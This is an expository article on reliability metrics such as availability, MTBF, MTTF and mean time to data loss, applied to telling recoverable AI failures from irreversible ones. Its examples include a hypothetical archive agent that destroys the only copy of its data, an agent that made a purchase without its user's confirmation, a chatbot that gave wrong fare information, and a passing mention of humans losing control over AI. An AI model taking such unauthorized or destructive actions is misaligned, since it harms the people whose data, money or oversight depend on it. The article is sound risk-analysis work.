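# Recoverable and irreversible failures: choosing reliability metrics and targets for AI

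## What availability and mean time between failures assume about repair

Reliability engineering is the study of how often systems fail, how long they run before failing, and how long people take to repair them. Two of its best-known measures are availability, the fraction of time a system is working, and mean time between failures (MTBF), the expected time from one failure of a repairable system to the next. Both suit equipment that people fix and put back into use, such as telephone exchanges, computer servers and delivery vans.

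Many failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are recoverable, meaning that people can restore what was lost within a stated time and at a stated cost. A chatbot that goes down for an hour and comes back is an example. A failure is irreversible if nobody can restore the loss within the period that matters, as when an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) deletes the only copy of an archive, a faulty diagnosis kills a patient, or humans permanently lose control over AI. The word "catastrophic" describes how severe a failure is, not whether it can be reversed. A week without electronic payments across a whole country would be catastrophic but recoverable. The loss of a family's only wedding photographs is irreversible, though it matters little to anyone outside that family.

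Availability calculations assume that a repair follows every failure, so a high availability figure is good news about the chatbot but no evidence about the archive.

### Failure before anyone repairs anything

*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) defines a failure as a transition from correct to incorrect service, where "service" means the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. The transition back is restoration, and the period between them is an outage. Repair is any work that restores correct service.

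These definitions and formulas don't account for how much damage a failure does or whether anyone can undo it. *Assessing Product Reliability*, the handbook from the US standards institute NIST, leaves it to the engineer and the customer to decide what counts as a failure. For assessment, it treats failures that kill people the same as a factory tool drifting slightly out of specification.

Start with a unit that nobody repairs. Its survival function, R(t), is the chance that it has not yet failed at time t, given that it was working at time 0. Engineers also call R(t) the unit's reliability. The failure rate, or hazard rate, is the chance of failure per unit of time, given that no failure has happened yet. If f(t) is the density of failures at time t among all the units that started out, then the failure rate is

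h(t) = f(t) / R(t)

because only the survivors can still fail. The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the expected running time until a failure, which is the average of t weighted by f(t).

NIST traces reliability theory to nineteenth-century insurers, who used it to price policies on ships and lives before engineers adopted it. Because a policyholder can die only once, the field's oldest terms described irreversible loss. NIST still uses "failure rate" only for first failures, and has a separate quantity, the rate of occurrence of failures, for systems that fail repeatedly.

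The simplest case is a constant failure rate, written λ. Then

R(t) = e^(−λt) and MTTF = 1/λ

A unit with a constant failure rate does not age, so its chance of failing in the next hour is the same after five hours as after five thousand. When t equals the mean, R(t) is 1/e, or about 37%, so 63% of units fail before they reach the MTTF. In NIST's worked case, the rate is 0.01 failures per hour, the mean is 100 hours, and 63.21% of units have failed by hour 100. A minority of very long-lived units pulls the mean up. With a constant failure rate and a mean of 100 years, a unit has slightly worse than even odds of reaching year 70 and nearly a 10% chance of failing in the first decade, though it is easy to misread that mean as a promise of roughly a century.

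Assuming a constant failure rate can be badly misleading. *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) discusses a magnetic disk with a quoted "MTTF" of 300,000 hours, about 34 years, but an expected operational lifetime of only 5 years. It suggests how both figures could appear on the same data sheet. The manufacturer might run 1,000 disks for 3,000 hours each and see 10 failures. The exposure, meaning the total use over which failures are counted, is 3 million disk-hours, so the manufacturer reports one failure per 300,000 hours. But no disk has run for longer than about four months. Many components follow a "bathtub curve", in which the failure rate starts high, drops to a long flat stretch, then rises steeply as parts wear out. The 34-year figure reflects only the failure rate during the flat stretch.

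### The cycle of work and repair

Now suppose that someone repairs the unit each time it fails. It runs for a time T₁, stays down for a time D₁, runs again for T₂, stays down for D₂, and so on. The mean time to repair (MTTR) is the expected time from a failure to restored service, the average of the D's. After N complete cycles, the fraction of time the system has spent working is

(T₁ + … + T_N) / (T₁ + … + T_N + D₁ + … + D_N)

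Divide the top and the bottom by N. The top becomes the average running time, and the bottom becomes the average running time plus the average repair time. As N grows, these averages settle down to their expected values, which gives the long-run or "steady-state" availability:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

The derivation needs many cycles but not a constant failure rate. Huang, in *STAT253/317 Lecture 17*, gives the general theorem for processes that earn a reward in each cycle; here the reward is working time. In the long run, the reward per unit of time equals the mean reward per cycle divided by the mean cycle length, provided that both means are finite and the cycles are independent and follow the same distribution.

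That last condition, that each repair returns the item to a state "as good as new", is a strong assumption. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), a chapter on how the US Department of Defense tests equipment, lists it among the department's standard assumptions. For a machine with many parts, the chapter finds it more defensible to assume that a repair leaves the machine roughly "as bad as old", because replacing one broken part leaves the rest as worn as before. Failures may then become more frequent as the machine ages. The chapter also warns that no system has a single true MTBF, because it varies with operating conditions, stresses and maintenance.

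Standards bodies do not even agree on what MTBF measures. An international technical report on safety systems, which the drilling industry's glossary reproduces in IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time Between Failures*, counts repair time, so that MTBF equals MTTF plus the time to restore service. The report calls the rival usage "very confusing". That usage appears in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, where Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015) gives the abbreviation MTBF to operating time alone. The same vocabulary has a separate entry, Electropedia's *time between failures* (2015), that includes both up time and down time. The convention from here on is the one that Saltzer and Kaashoek also use, with repair time included:

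MTBF = MTTF + MTTR

A system with an MTTF of 999 hours and an MTTR of 1 hour has an MTBF of 1,000 hours and an availability of 999/1,000, or 99.9%, which engineers call "three nines". Over a year of 8,760 hours, it will fail about nine times and be down for about nine hours in total, which most offices would tolerate.

With a constant failure rate, the chance that the system runs for a year without failing is e^(−8,760/999), or about 0.016% (one in 6,400). This probability matters only if the first failure ends the process rather than causing an hour of downtime, and in that case the 99.9% availability is irrelevant. A 99.9% chance of a year without failure would require an MTTF of about 8.8 million hours, or a thousand years, which is almost 9,000 times the system's current MTTF.

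Two systems with the same availability can also run for very different lengths of time before they first fail. Saltzer and Kaashoek compare one three-nines system that fails briefly every day with another that has a single eight-hour outage each year. If both have constant failure rates and the first failure is final, the second system has about a 37% chance of lasting a year, and the first has effectively none. "Any single measure should always be suspect," they write, and availability is especially suspect because engineers can raise it either by making failures rarer or by making repairs faster. A system that fails ten times as often but recovers in six minutes instead of an hour still has three-nines availability. This may well be the cheaper and better choice for a website, but faster repair doesn't help when the first failure is final.

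### What happens as repair slows and stops

Keep the MTTF at 999 hours and let repairs take longer.

| Mean time to repair | Long-run availability | MTBF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 1 day | 97.7% | 1,023 hours |
| 30 days | 58.1% | 1,719 hours |
| 1 year | 10.2% | 9,759 hours |
| 10 years | 1.1% | 88,599 hours |
| Never | 0% | No second failure |

Long-run availability is a useful metric only when failed systems can be repaired. As the repair rate approaches zero, availability falls to zero for every system that will eventually fail, however long it runs first. If nobody can repair them, a machine that lasts a week and one that lasts a thousand years both have an availability of zero.

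MTBF includes repair time, so it gets longer as repairs get slower. A reader who takes a high MTBF as a good sign would therefore prefer the system in the ten-year row. If the system is never repaired, there is no second failure to measure to, and MTBF has no finite value. Under the operating-time convention, MTBF would stay at 999 hours in every row, but this convention also requires a system that returns to operation. MTTR requires a restoration to end the measurement. Only MTTF is unaffected, because it measures only the time to the first failure.

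The change is easier to follow over time. Let μ be a constant repair rate, equal to 1/MTTR, and let A(t) be the chance that the system is working at time t. Working systems fail at rate λ and broken ones return at rate μ, so

dA/dt = μ(1 − A) − λA

When the two flows balance, A equals μ/(λ + μ), which is the steady-state formula in other symbols. For a system that is working at the start, the full solution is

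A(t) = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] e^(−(λ + μ)t)

When the repair rate μ is zero, the first term disappears and A(t) = e^(−λt), which is the survival function. Without repair, the probability that a system is up at time t equals the probability that it has not failed by then.

One can still compute an average availability over a limited period, but the result depends mostly on the length of the period. A system with an MTTF of 999 hours and no repair has an expected average availability of 71% over the first 30 days, 11% over the first year and about 1% over the first ten years.

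Whether a system can be repaired depends partly on what surrounds it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats maintenance as work by an external agent, such as a technician with test equipment, and places repair in a larger system that contains both the broken machine and the people who fix it. Its example of a system closed to such work is the hardware of a deep space probe. The same circuit board might have an MTTR of an hour in a data centre and none on the probe. By the same reasoning, a failure that removes the repairers, or their power to act, is irreversible for as long as they are absent or powerless, even if the fix would have been simple.

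The National Research Council recommends mean time to failure (MTTF) for items discarded after a failure, since each fails at most once. It adds that an item can be non-repairable for only some kinds of failure. A jet engine, for example, gets routine minor maintenance but is non-repairable with respect to catastrophic failures, so a single machine may need two sets of measures.

### Availability, reliability and safety

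Computer scientists who work on dependability, the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust, have long distinguished availability, reliability and safety. Avižienis and colleagues define availability as "readiness for correct service", reliability as "continuity of correct service", and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A lift that stops at the nearest floor whenever two sensors disagree is unreliable and often unavailable, but it may be very safe. Designers cannot always achieve all three properties, and Avižienis and colleagues note that availability and safety can conflict.

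*Computer System Analysis* (Sanders, 2006), a set of course slides, gives the definitions in symbols. Availability at time t is the chance that service is proper at that moment, whatever happened earlier. Reliability, R(t), is the chance that service is proper throughout the interval from 0 to t. Safety, S(t), is the chance that no catastrophic failure occurs in that interval. A system that fails and recovers a hundred times therefore stops being reliable at the first failure, but it remains safe if none of the failures is catastrophic.

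Avižienis and colleagues wrote in a 2001 report that "safety is thus reliability with respect to catastrophic failures". They group correct service and every outage due to a non-catastrophic failure into one "safe state", and safety measures the time until the system leaves it. Ordinary breakdowns and repairs happen within the safe state, so the measured time continues through them.

This measure is nearly right for irreversible failures, but it sorts failures by severity, not by whether anyone can undo the harm. In the 2004 taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when the cost of the harm is orders of magnitude, "or even incommensurably", higher than the benefit of correct service. If we instead group the states by reversibility, with every recoverable failure inside the boundary and every irreversible one outside, the same construction gives the survival probability,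 which is the chance that no irreversible failure happens within a stated period. A national payments outage that ends after a week then leaves the system inside the boundary despite the damage, while deleting the only copy of an archive puts it outside, even if the archive was worth very little.

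## Modelling a system with both repairable and permanent failures

Most systems that can fail irreversibly also fail in repairable ways, usually far more often. Calculating the survival probability of such a system requires a model of both kinds of failure. The simplest has three states: working, under repair and permanently lost.

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's archive. Every few weeks it crashes, and staff restart it. Very rarely, while it is running, it destroys the only copy of the archive. The model needs three constant rates:

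- a, the rate at which a working agent has a repairable failure
- m, the rate at which staff complete repairs, so that the mean time to repair is 1/m
- c, the rate at which a working agent has a permanent failure

An agent that is down for repair cannot touch the archive, so permanent failure can happen only while the agent is working. The lost state is absorbing, which means the system never leaves it. The model is a Markov chain, so the chance of each next move depends only on the present state, not on the earlier history or the time already spent in that state.

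*Reliability and Availability Engineering* (Trivedi and Bobbio, 2017) distinguishes availability models, where the system can return from failed states to working ones, from reliability models, where every failed state is absorbing, meaning the system never leaves it. The archive agent needs a model that combines the two, so that it can return to work after a repair but a loss is permanent.

### Mean time to loss and survival probability

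Let T be the mean time to loss for an agent that is working now, and U the mean time to loss for one that is under repair. A working agent runs for 1/(a + c) hours on average before something fails. That failure is repairable with probability a/(a + c), and otherwise the archive is gone. A repair takes 1/m hours on average and puts the agent back where it started. So

T = 1/(a + c) + [a/(a + c)] U

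U = 1/m + T

Put the second equation into the first, multiply through by (a + c), and most of the terms cancel:

T = (1/c)(1 + a/m)

Here 1/c is the mean running time before a permanent failure, and a/m is the number of repair hours per running hour. Repairs lengthen the calendar time before a permanent failure but don't change the running time.

For the survival probability, let S(t) be the chance that the agent has not destroyed the archive by time t, and W(t) the chance that it is working at time t. Loss can come only from the working state, so

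dS/dt = −c W(t)

Among agents that have not yet destroyed their archives, the working share soon settles close to A = m/(a + m), which is the availability computed as if permanent failures did not exist. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Markov Methods*, put the settling time at typically two to three times the mean repair time. After that W(t) is very nearly A times S(t), and

S(t) ≈ e^(−Act)

The approximation is good when repairs happen much faster than permanent failures. Its mean is exactly right, since 1/(Ac) equals (1/c)(1 + a/m).

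Suppose a system has one crash per 500 running hours, two-hour repairs and one permanent failure per million running hours, so a = 1/500, m = 1/2 and c = 1/1,000,000. Its availability is 99.6%, and its mean time to loss is 1,004,000 hours, or about 115 years. The probability that it survives ten years (87,600 hours) is e^(−0.0873), or about 92%. This approximation differs from the exact solution of the equations by less than one part in a million.

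A manager might count crashes and archive losses together and divide the running hours by the total number of failures. This pooled MTBF is 1/(a + c), or 499.75 hours. Including repair time would add about two hours to it and to each of the pooled figures below. The table compares this base case with two changes to the agent.

| | Base case | Permanent failures 10 times as frequent | Crashes half as frequent |
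|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled MTBF, running time only | 499.75 hours | 497.5 hours | 999 hours |
| Availability, ignoring permanent failures | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Mean time to loss | 1,004,000 hours | 100,400 hours | 1,002,000 hours |
| Ten-year survival | 92% | 42% | 92% |

Making permanent failures ten times as frequent cuts the chance of keeping the archive for ten years from 92% to 42%, but it changes the pooled MTBF by less than half a per cent, which few people would notice in a monthly report. Halving the number of crashes doubles the pooled MTBF but very slightly lowers that chance (by under 0.02 percentage points), because an agent that crashes less spends slightly more time running.

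The pooled figure behaves this way because nearly all the failures it averages are crashes. One failure in 2,001 is permanent in the base case, and one in 201 is permanent after the tenfold increase. Anyone reporting on such a system therefore has to count crashes and permanent failures separately and give a rate for each.

### Separate mean times for dangerous and safe failure

Reliability engineers met the same problem in protective equipment, which can fail safely, by shutting a plant down for no reason, or dangerously, by not shutting it down when it should. Trivedi and Bobbio model such a device with one working state and two absorbing ones, fail-safe and fail-danger. The distribution of the time to dangerous failure is then "defective" (its probabilities add up to less than 1) because some devices fail safe first and never reach the dangerous state. An ordinary mean over all devices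 is infinite, so "mean time to dangerous failure" must be defined more carefully.

One option is to average the time to failure over only the devices that do fail dangerously. Choi and Trivedi (1993), in *Conditional MTTF and its computation in Markov reliability models*, developed a method for calculating this conditional mean and the probability of ending in each absorbing state, and applied it to unsafe and hazardous failures. Choi, Wang and Trivedi (1998), in *Analysis of conditional MTTF of fault-tolerant systems*, applied it to a disk array and fault-tolerant software.

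The conditional mean is easy to misread without that probability. If nobody ever repairs the archive agent, its first failure of either kind ends its service. The mean time to that failure is 499.75 hours both for agents whose first failure destroys the archive and for those that merely crash, because with constant rates the timing of the first failure is independent of its kind. Only the probability that the agent's service ends in archive loss, 1 in 2,001, shows how rare that loss is.

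Bukowski and Goble (2001), in *Defining mean time-to-failure in a particular failure-state for multi-failure-state systems*, defined MTTFD as the mean for "fail dangerous" and MTTFS as the mean for "fail safe". Each can be calculated as the ordinary MTTF of a modified Markov model, and the modifications can represent different repair and maintenance policies. The archive formula, (1/c)(1 + a/m), is a similar kind of mean. It gives the mean time until loss, including time spent on crashes and repairs.

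In a method that works for larger models, Lundteigen and Rausand remove every transition out of the states that count as failed, delete those states from the table of rates, and solve for the expected time spent in the remaining states. The choice of which states count as failed determines what the answer means. If only the lost state is absorbing, the archive agent has a mean time to failure (MTTF) of 1,004,000 hours. If the repair state is also absorbing, the MTTF is 499.75 hours with the same rates. Anyone quoting an MTTF for a system with several kinds of failure should say which kinds it counts.

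The US Department of Defense also measures some kinds of failure separately. The National Academies chapter on its reliability testing lists mean time between critical failures and mean time between system aborts. These measures group failures by their effect on a mission. They would keep minor faults from obscuring serious ones, but they would not distinguish a recoverable abort from the loss of an aircraft.

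### When slow repair causes the loss

In the archive model, slower repair lengthens the time to loss. If restarts took 500 hours instead of two, availability would drop to 50% and the mean time to loss would rise to 2 million hours, because the agent would be switched off, and unable to do harm, half the time. Its risk per hour of useful work would not change.

A redundant disk array permanently loses data when a second disk fails before staff or software have repaired the first failure. *A Case for Redundant Arrays of Inexpensive Disks (RAID)* (Patterson, Gibson and Katz, 1988) proposed replacing large, expensive disks with many small, cheap ones. The obstacle was reliability, because a hundred disks that each fail once per 30,000 hours would have their first failure after 300 hours on average, which is less than two weeks. The paper's solution was to add check disks, which hold redundant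 information that a controller can use to recompute a failed disk's contents and write them to a replacement.

In a fault-tolerant storage system, a dead disk is a recoverable failure. *Reliability Models for Highly Fault-tolerant Storage Systems* (2013) distinguishes a data loss, such as the failure of one drive, from an irrecoverable data loss, which occurs when more drives fail than the system can tolerate. The standard measure of irrecoverable data loss is the mean time to data loss (MTTDL). Greenan, Plank and Wylie (2010), in *Mean time to meaningless*, define it as the expected time until so many failures have occurred that at least one block of data cannot be retrieved or reconstructed.

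Take an array of n disks that tolerates one failure. Each disk fails at rate λ, and a rebuild finishes at rate μ, so the mean rebuild time is 1/μ. Let T₀ be the mean time to data loss when all the disks work, and T₁ the mean when one has failed. With every disk working, the first failure comes after 1/(nλ) hours on average:

T₀ = 1/(nλ) + T₁

With one disk down, either a surviving disk fails, at rate (n − 1)λ, and the data are gone, or the rebuild finishes, at rate μ, and the array is whole again:

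T₁ = 1/[(n − 1)λ + μ] + {μ/[(n − 1)λ + μ]} T₀

Solving the pair gives

MTTDL = T₀ = [μ + (2n − 1)λ] / [n(n − 1)λ²]

Rebuilds are normally far faster than failures, so μ dwarfs the other term in the numerator. Writing MTTF for the mean life of one disk and MTTR for the mean rebuild time, we get the usual formula:

MTTDL ≈ MTTF² / [n(n − 1) × MTTR]

The mean time to data loss is inversely proportional to the rebuild time, so doubling the rebuild time halves it. Doubling the life of each disk quadruples the mean time to data loss, because a loss requires two disk failures.

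If each of 8 disks fails once per million hours on average and a rebuild takes 24 hours, the formula gives a mean time to data loss of 10¹²/(8 × 7 × 24), or about 744 million hours (85,000 years). A rougher calculation gives the same result. Some disk in the array fails about every 125,000 hours, or 14 years, and the chance that one of the other seven fails during the 24-hour rebuild is about 1 in 6,000. Multiplying 14 years by 6,000 gives roughly 85,000 years. If nobody ever replaced a failed disk, the mean would be about 31 years.

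Patterson and colleagues calculated a mean time to failure of more than 500 years for a hundred data disks with a full set of duplicates and one-hour repairs, and noted in their table that this exceeds the product's useful life. They called extremely long means "overkill" because owners replace obsolete disks whatever their expected lifetime. They also warned that the calculation covered only the disk mechanisms, not the software or the rest of the electronics, and that an earthquake or a power surge could break several disks at once.

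### A missing route to loss

The assumed rate of one failure per million hours is somewhat optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report* says that Backblaze, a cloud storage company, had 4,317 failures in about 115.6 million drive-days in 2025, or one failure per 643,000 hours. The formula squares the disk's mean life, so the mean time to data loss falls to about 35,000 years, which is still too long for data loss to be a practical concern.

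Unreadable sectors matter much more. A sector is a small patch of a disk, and it can go bad without anyone noticing until something tries to read it. A rebuild has to read all the surviving disks in full. If any sector is unreadable, that piece of data is lost even though no second disk has failed. Greenan and colleagues use an example with a 2.6% chance of finding an unreadable sector when reading an entire disk. If these errors are independent across the seven surviving disks, about one rebuild in six ends with a permanent loss.

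To add this to the chain, let q be the chance that a rebuild meets an unreadable sector. Completed rebuilds return the array to full health at rate μ(1 − q) and lead to the lost state at rate μq. The same method as before gives

MTTDL = [μ + (2n − 1)λ] / {nλ[(n − 1)λ + μq]}

With q at about 0.17, the answer for the 8-disk array falls a thousandfold.

| Rebuild time | Mean time to data loss, disk failures only | With unreadable sectors |
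|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 85,000 years | 85 years |
| 1 week | 12,200 years | 84 years |
| 30 days | 2,900 years | 83 years |

In the right-hand column, rebuild time has almost no effect on the risk. Most of the risk comes from having to rebuild at all, whereas in the simpler model it came from how long the rebuild takes. An engineer using the simpler model would spend money on faster rebuilds. With the results in the right-hand column, it makes more sense to spend it on scrubbing, which means reading through the disks at regular intervals to find bad sectors early, or on a second check disk, so that one bad sector during a rebuild does no harm.

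With a second check disk, an 8-disk array can tolerate two failures. Under the same simplifications, the disk-only formula gives this array a mean time to data loss of roughly 590 million years. That figure is unrealistic because something the model leaves out, such as a fire, a software fault or a technician pulling out the wrong drive, would destroy the data long before then.

### Does the mean predict anything over ten years?

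Greenan and colleagues first object that the mean time to data loss (MTTDL), the area under the survival curve from now to infinity, covers far more time than anyone runs a disk array. They cite Pergamum, an archival storage design with an estimated MTTDL of 1,400 years, and argue that designers can learn very little from this figure about the chance of failure during a realistic service life. They suggest that a designer wants to know the probability and extent of data loss in each of the first ten years.

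This objection is only partly right. If losses arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to data loss (MTTDL) can be converted to a survival probability, e^(−t/MTTDL). An MTTDL of 1,400 years would then imply a 0.7% chance of loss in ten years, which is the sort of number a designer wants. *Reliability Models for Highly Fault-tolerant Storage Systems* credits this conversion to Garth Gibson, one of the inventors of disk arrays. The conversion's accuracy depends on the array.

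In *When MTTDLs Are Not Good Enough*, Pâris, Schwarz and colleagues (2008) compared the chance of data loss estimated from the mean time to data loss with exact solutions of the Markov models for five kinds of array. For arrays whose disks are promptly replaced, the two agreed well as long as the repair rate was well above a thousand times the failure rate of a single disk. In the 8-disk example the ratio is above 40,000, so the conversion is safe there. A mean of 85,000 years implies about a 1 in 8,500 chance of loss in ten years, and a mean of 85 years implies about 1 in 9.

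The conversion failed badly for arrays that nobody repairs. Pâris and colleagues compared a single disk with a mirrored pair, two disks holding the same data. The pair's mean time to data loss is only 1.5 times the single disk's, but the pair can run about 32 times as long before its chance of loss reaches 0.1%. Both disks start out working, so the pair's rate of data loss begins at zero and rises only as it becomes likely that one of them has failed. The mean combines this low early risk with the higher risk of later decades, so a constant rate derived from it greatly overstates the early risk. The same is true of the 8-disk array if nobody replaces failed disks. A constant rate based on its mean of 31 years gives a 15% chance of loss within five years, while the exact figure is about 4%.

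### Constant rates and memoryless repair

The other objections concern the chain itself, so they apply to any number derived from it, including a survival probability. Greenan and colleagues report that Weibull distributions, which allow the failure rate to rise or fall with age, fit field data on disk failures better than a constant rate does, and that sector errors come in bursts. Exponential distributions also fit repair times poorly, because they give a real chance that a rebuild will finish in a few minutes and a small chance that it will last almost indefinitely. An actual rebuild has a minimum length set by the speed of the disk and, in a well-run system, a maximum.

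Elerath and Pecht (2009), in *A Highly Accurate Method for Assessing Reliability of Redundant Arrays*, fitted distributions to field data for disk failures, restoration times, read errors and scrubbing, then used them to simulate arrays. Their model predicted between 2 and 1,500 times as many double disk failures as the MTTDL method, and its results closely matched field data from a group of 14 drives. The chain, with its constant rates and missing causes, can thus make an array look far more reliable than it is. Pâris and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction, since converting the mean to a constant rate can make the early years look worse than the chain implies. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, and the chain's error is much more serious because it can reach a factor of 1,500.

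Because the chain is memoryless, it also treats the whole array as good as new after each rebuild, though only the replacement disk is new. In arrays that tolerate two or more failures, the chain discards the progress of a rebuild if another disk fails before it finishes. Greenan and colleagues give the example of a disk that is 90% rebuilt when another fails. Only the remaining 10% is exposed to sector errors, but the model treats the whole disk as exposed and so overstates the danger. They recommend simulation because a simulator can separately track the age of each disk and the progress of each rebuild.

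### How likely a loss is, and how large

The MTTDL also doesn't measure how much data is lost, so one unreadable sector counts the same as the destruction of a whole array. Greenan and colleagues proposed the normalized magnitude of data loss (NOMDL), the expected number of bytes lost per usable terabyte within a stated period. To estimate it, a simulator draws failure and repair times for each disk, steps through them in order, checks after each failure whether any data are beyond recovery, and stops at the end of the period. Over many runs, the share without a loss estimates the survival probability, and the average number of bytes lost, divided by the usable capacity, gives the NOMDL.

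Greenan and colleagues compared five metrics on one system, an array of eight one-terabyte disks with periodic scrubbing and a ten-year service life. The MTTDL was 37.60 years. The "bit half-life", the time by which the system has an even chance of having lost data, was 26.06 years. Two other metrics gave 3.32 data loss events per petabyte per year and 183 double disk failures per thousand arrays. The NOMDL was 14.41 bytes lost per usable terabyte in ten years. They judged that only the NOMDL was calculable, meaningful, understandable and comparable between systems.

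The MTTDL, the half-life and the figure of 3.32 all express the same Markov model result in different units, so any errors in the model affect all three. The half-life is the MTTDL multiplied by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The figure of 3.32 is one loss per 37.60 years divided by the array's eight terabytes.

The published figure of 14.41 bytes per usable terabyte probably reflects unreadable sectors and almost nothing else. For the array's seven usable terabytes, it gives an expected loss of about 100 bytes in ten years, less than a single 512-byte sector. But if two whole disks fail together, the loss is on the order of a terabyte. With the failure and rebuild rates used earlier, the chance of this over ten years is about 1 in 8,500, which would add more than 100 million bytes to the expected loss. A simulation of 10,000 arrays would contain about one double disk failure at that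 rate and could easily contain none, so its average is an unreliable estimate of the loss from these rare, large failures.

Mann, Anderson and Rychlik (2012), in *On the Reliability of RAID Systems*, consider any data loss unacceptable, so they ask only whether a loss occurs and ignore its size. They prefer to measure the probability of data loss within a specified deployment time, which is five years in their examples. This equals one minus the survival probability over that time. An owner can compare it directly with the risk they are willing to take over the life of the equipment.

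Whether to measure the expected amount of data lost or the probability of losing any depends on whether losing more data is worse than losing less. Suppose six disks hold two copies of everything. If the disks form three mirrored pairs, then after one disk fails, data is lost only if its partner also fails before the rebuild finishes, but the loss is a full disk's worth. If each disk's second copies are spread evenly over the other five, any second failure during the rebuild destroys data, but only a fifth as much. With equal rebuild times, the expected loss is the same, but the spread-out arrangement is five times as likely to lose something. A company storing millions of independent customer photographs might be indifferent between the two. For a single encrypted database that is useless with any part missing, the pairs are clearly better.

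Several later metrics account for the size of a loss while keeping the mean. *Expected Annual Fraction of Data Loss as a Metric for Data Storage* (Iliadis and Venkatesan, 2014) calculates the expected share of stored data lost each year and reports it alongside the MTTDL. Its formulas allow for Weibull and other realistic failure distributions, so the approach doesn't require constant failure rates. *Relations between entity sizes and error correction coding codewords and data loss* counts lost files or objects instead of bytes, which is closer to what a user notices when a small gap ruins a large file. *Reliability of Erasure Coded Storage Systems* (2014) derives an upper bound on the probability of loss when repairs take a fixed time, without assuming exponential repair times.

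If the first loss leaves nothing of value, as when an agent destroys an entire archive, every possible loss is the same size. Multiplying the probability of loss by that size adds no information, so the probability of loss within a stated time is the figure to report.

### What the mean is still good for

Greenan and colleagues criticise the MTTDL but accept that it may be useful for quick, relative comparisons. *Durability and Availability of Erasure-Coded Storage Systems with Concurrent Maintenance* (2023) takes the same position and calls the absolute values meaningless. Iliadis and Venkatesan say the MTTDL has proved useful for weighing trade-offs and estimating the effect of individual parameters. The formula for the 8-disk array takes a minute to work out, and it shows that the MTTDL rises more than proportionally with disk lifetime and that larger groups are riskier.

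Comparing mean times to data loss is safest between similar designs that share the same causes of loss. The mirrored pair's mean understates its early advantage over a single disk by a factor of about 20, and accounting for unreadable sectors reduces a large apparent gain from faster rebuilds to almost nothing. The model used to calculate the mean can also give the chance of loss in the first five or ten years, which is the number to compare with a target.

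## Sorting AI failures by whether they can be undone

In the archive model, crashes lead to the repair state and the destruction of the archive leads to the lost state. For a real AI system, someone has to sort failures into these states before doing any of those calculations, and the right state isn't always obvious. A deleted database may be recoverable from a backup, while a leaked file can't be made secret again even though its owner still has it.

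### Five questions about each failure

For each failure that a system has had or could have, ask:

1. What is the loss? The answer should name records, money, a secret, a life or an hour of service, rather than the fault behind it.
2. Who could restore it? This has to be a person or organisation with the skill, the access and the authority.
3. How long does the chance to restore it last? Backups expire, banks set deadlines for disputing payments, and a tumour that a diagnostic AI missed may be treatable for only a few months.
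4. What would restoration cost, and would anyone pay it?
5. Do the means of restoration survive the failure? A backup on the same disk as the original does not survive the disk, and a cyberattack that locks out every administrator also locks out the people who would repair the damage.

A failure is recoverable if somebody has the means to restore what was lost, can act in time and is willing to spend the money and effort required. Until all three conditions are confirmed, it is safer to treat the failure as irreversible, because the mistake of treating an irreversible failure as recoverable may be discovered only when it is too late to correct.

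It helps to know what can be undone before anything goes wrong. An AI agent that runs for weeks accumulates task lists, permissions, passwords and effects on outside systems. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend recording how recoverable each one is. They also list reversibility among the requirements on an agent's conduct, next to authorization, honesty and privacy. On that view, an agent told to take only reversible steps has failed as soon as it takes an irreversible one, even if no harm follows.

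How long a failure can be undone matters only relative to how long people take to notice it. Suppose an agent silently corrupts a company's customer records, and the company keeps seven days of backups. Staff who notice on day 3 can restore the records, but by day 9 every remaining backup contains the corrupted version. If the time to notice follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two days, the same fault is irreversible in about 3% of cases (e^(−7/2)) and recoverable in the rest.

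Classifying every crash as recoverable can understate permanent failures considerably when crashes are common, even if only 3% of silent corruptions are discovered too late to repair. The archive agent crashes once per 500 running hours and destroys the archive outright once per million. Suppose that one crash in a hundred also silently corrupts the archive, with the same backups and the same delay in noticing. Late discovery then causes a permanent loss about once per 1.7 million running hours, which raises the agent's total rate of permanent failure by 60%.

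### Undoing, compensating and containing

Remedies differ in how much they restore. Exact undoing restores the original, as when staff reload a deleted file from a backup. Compensation provides a substitute for what was lost, usually money. Containment stops the loss from growing. Some losses have no remedy.

Financial losses are the easiest to reverse. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without its user's confirmation. A refund would almost exactly undo that loss, because one dollar can replace another. In a case that Pan and colleagues cite, Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to pay him damages, which could replace the money he had lost.

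Suppose an agent emails a patient's medical file to a stranger, who reads it. The clinic can ask the stranger to delete the file, which may limit the harm, and can pay the patient, which may compensate for it, but neither step can undo the disclosure.

Compensation makes a failure recoverable only if it fully replaces the loss for the person who suffered it. A refund does this for an unwanted purchase, but no payment to a dead patient's family does. Containment never makes a failure recoverable, although it can keep a small irreversible loss from becoming a large one.

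A single failure often causes several losses, and whether each can be undone is a separate question. If an AI system misreads a scan and a surgeon needlessly removes a patient's organ, the hospital can refund the bill and the wound will probably heal, but the loss of the organ is permanent.

### Final for the victim, recurrent for the fleet

When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the operator repairs or replaces the car, settles the claim and keeps the rest of the fleet running. Death is an absorbing state for the pedestrian, but for the fleet the crash is one event in a series, so the operator can calculate a rate. If each of 10,000 cars has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in a given year, the operator should expect a death about once every ten years. Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ only in where they draw the boundary of the system.

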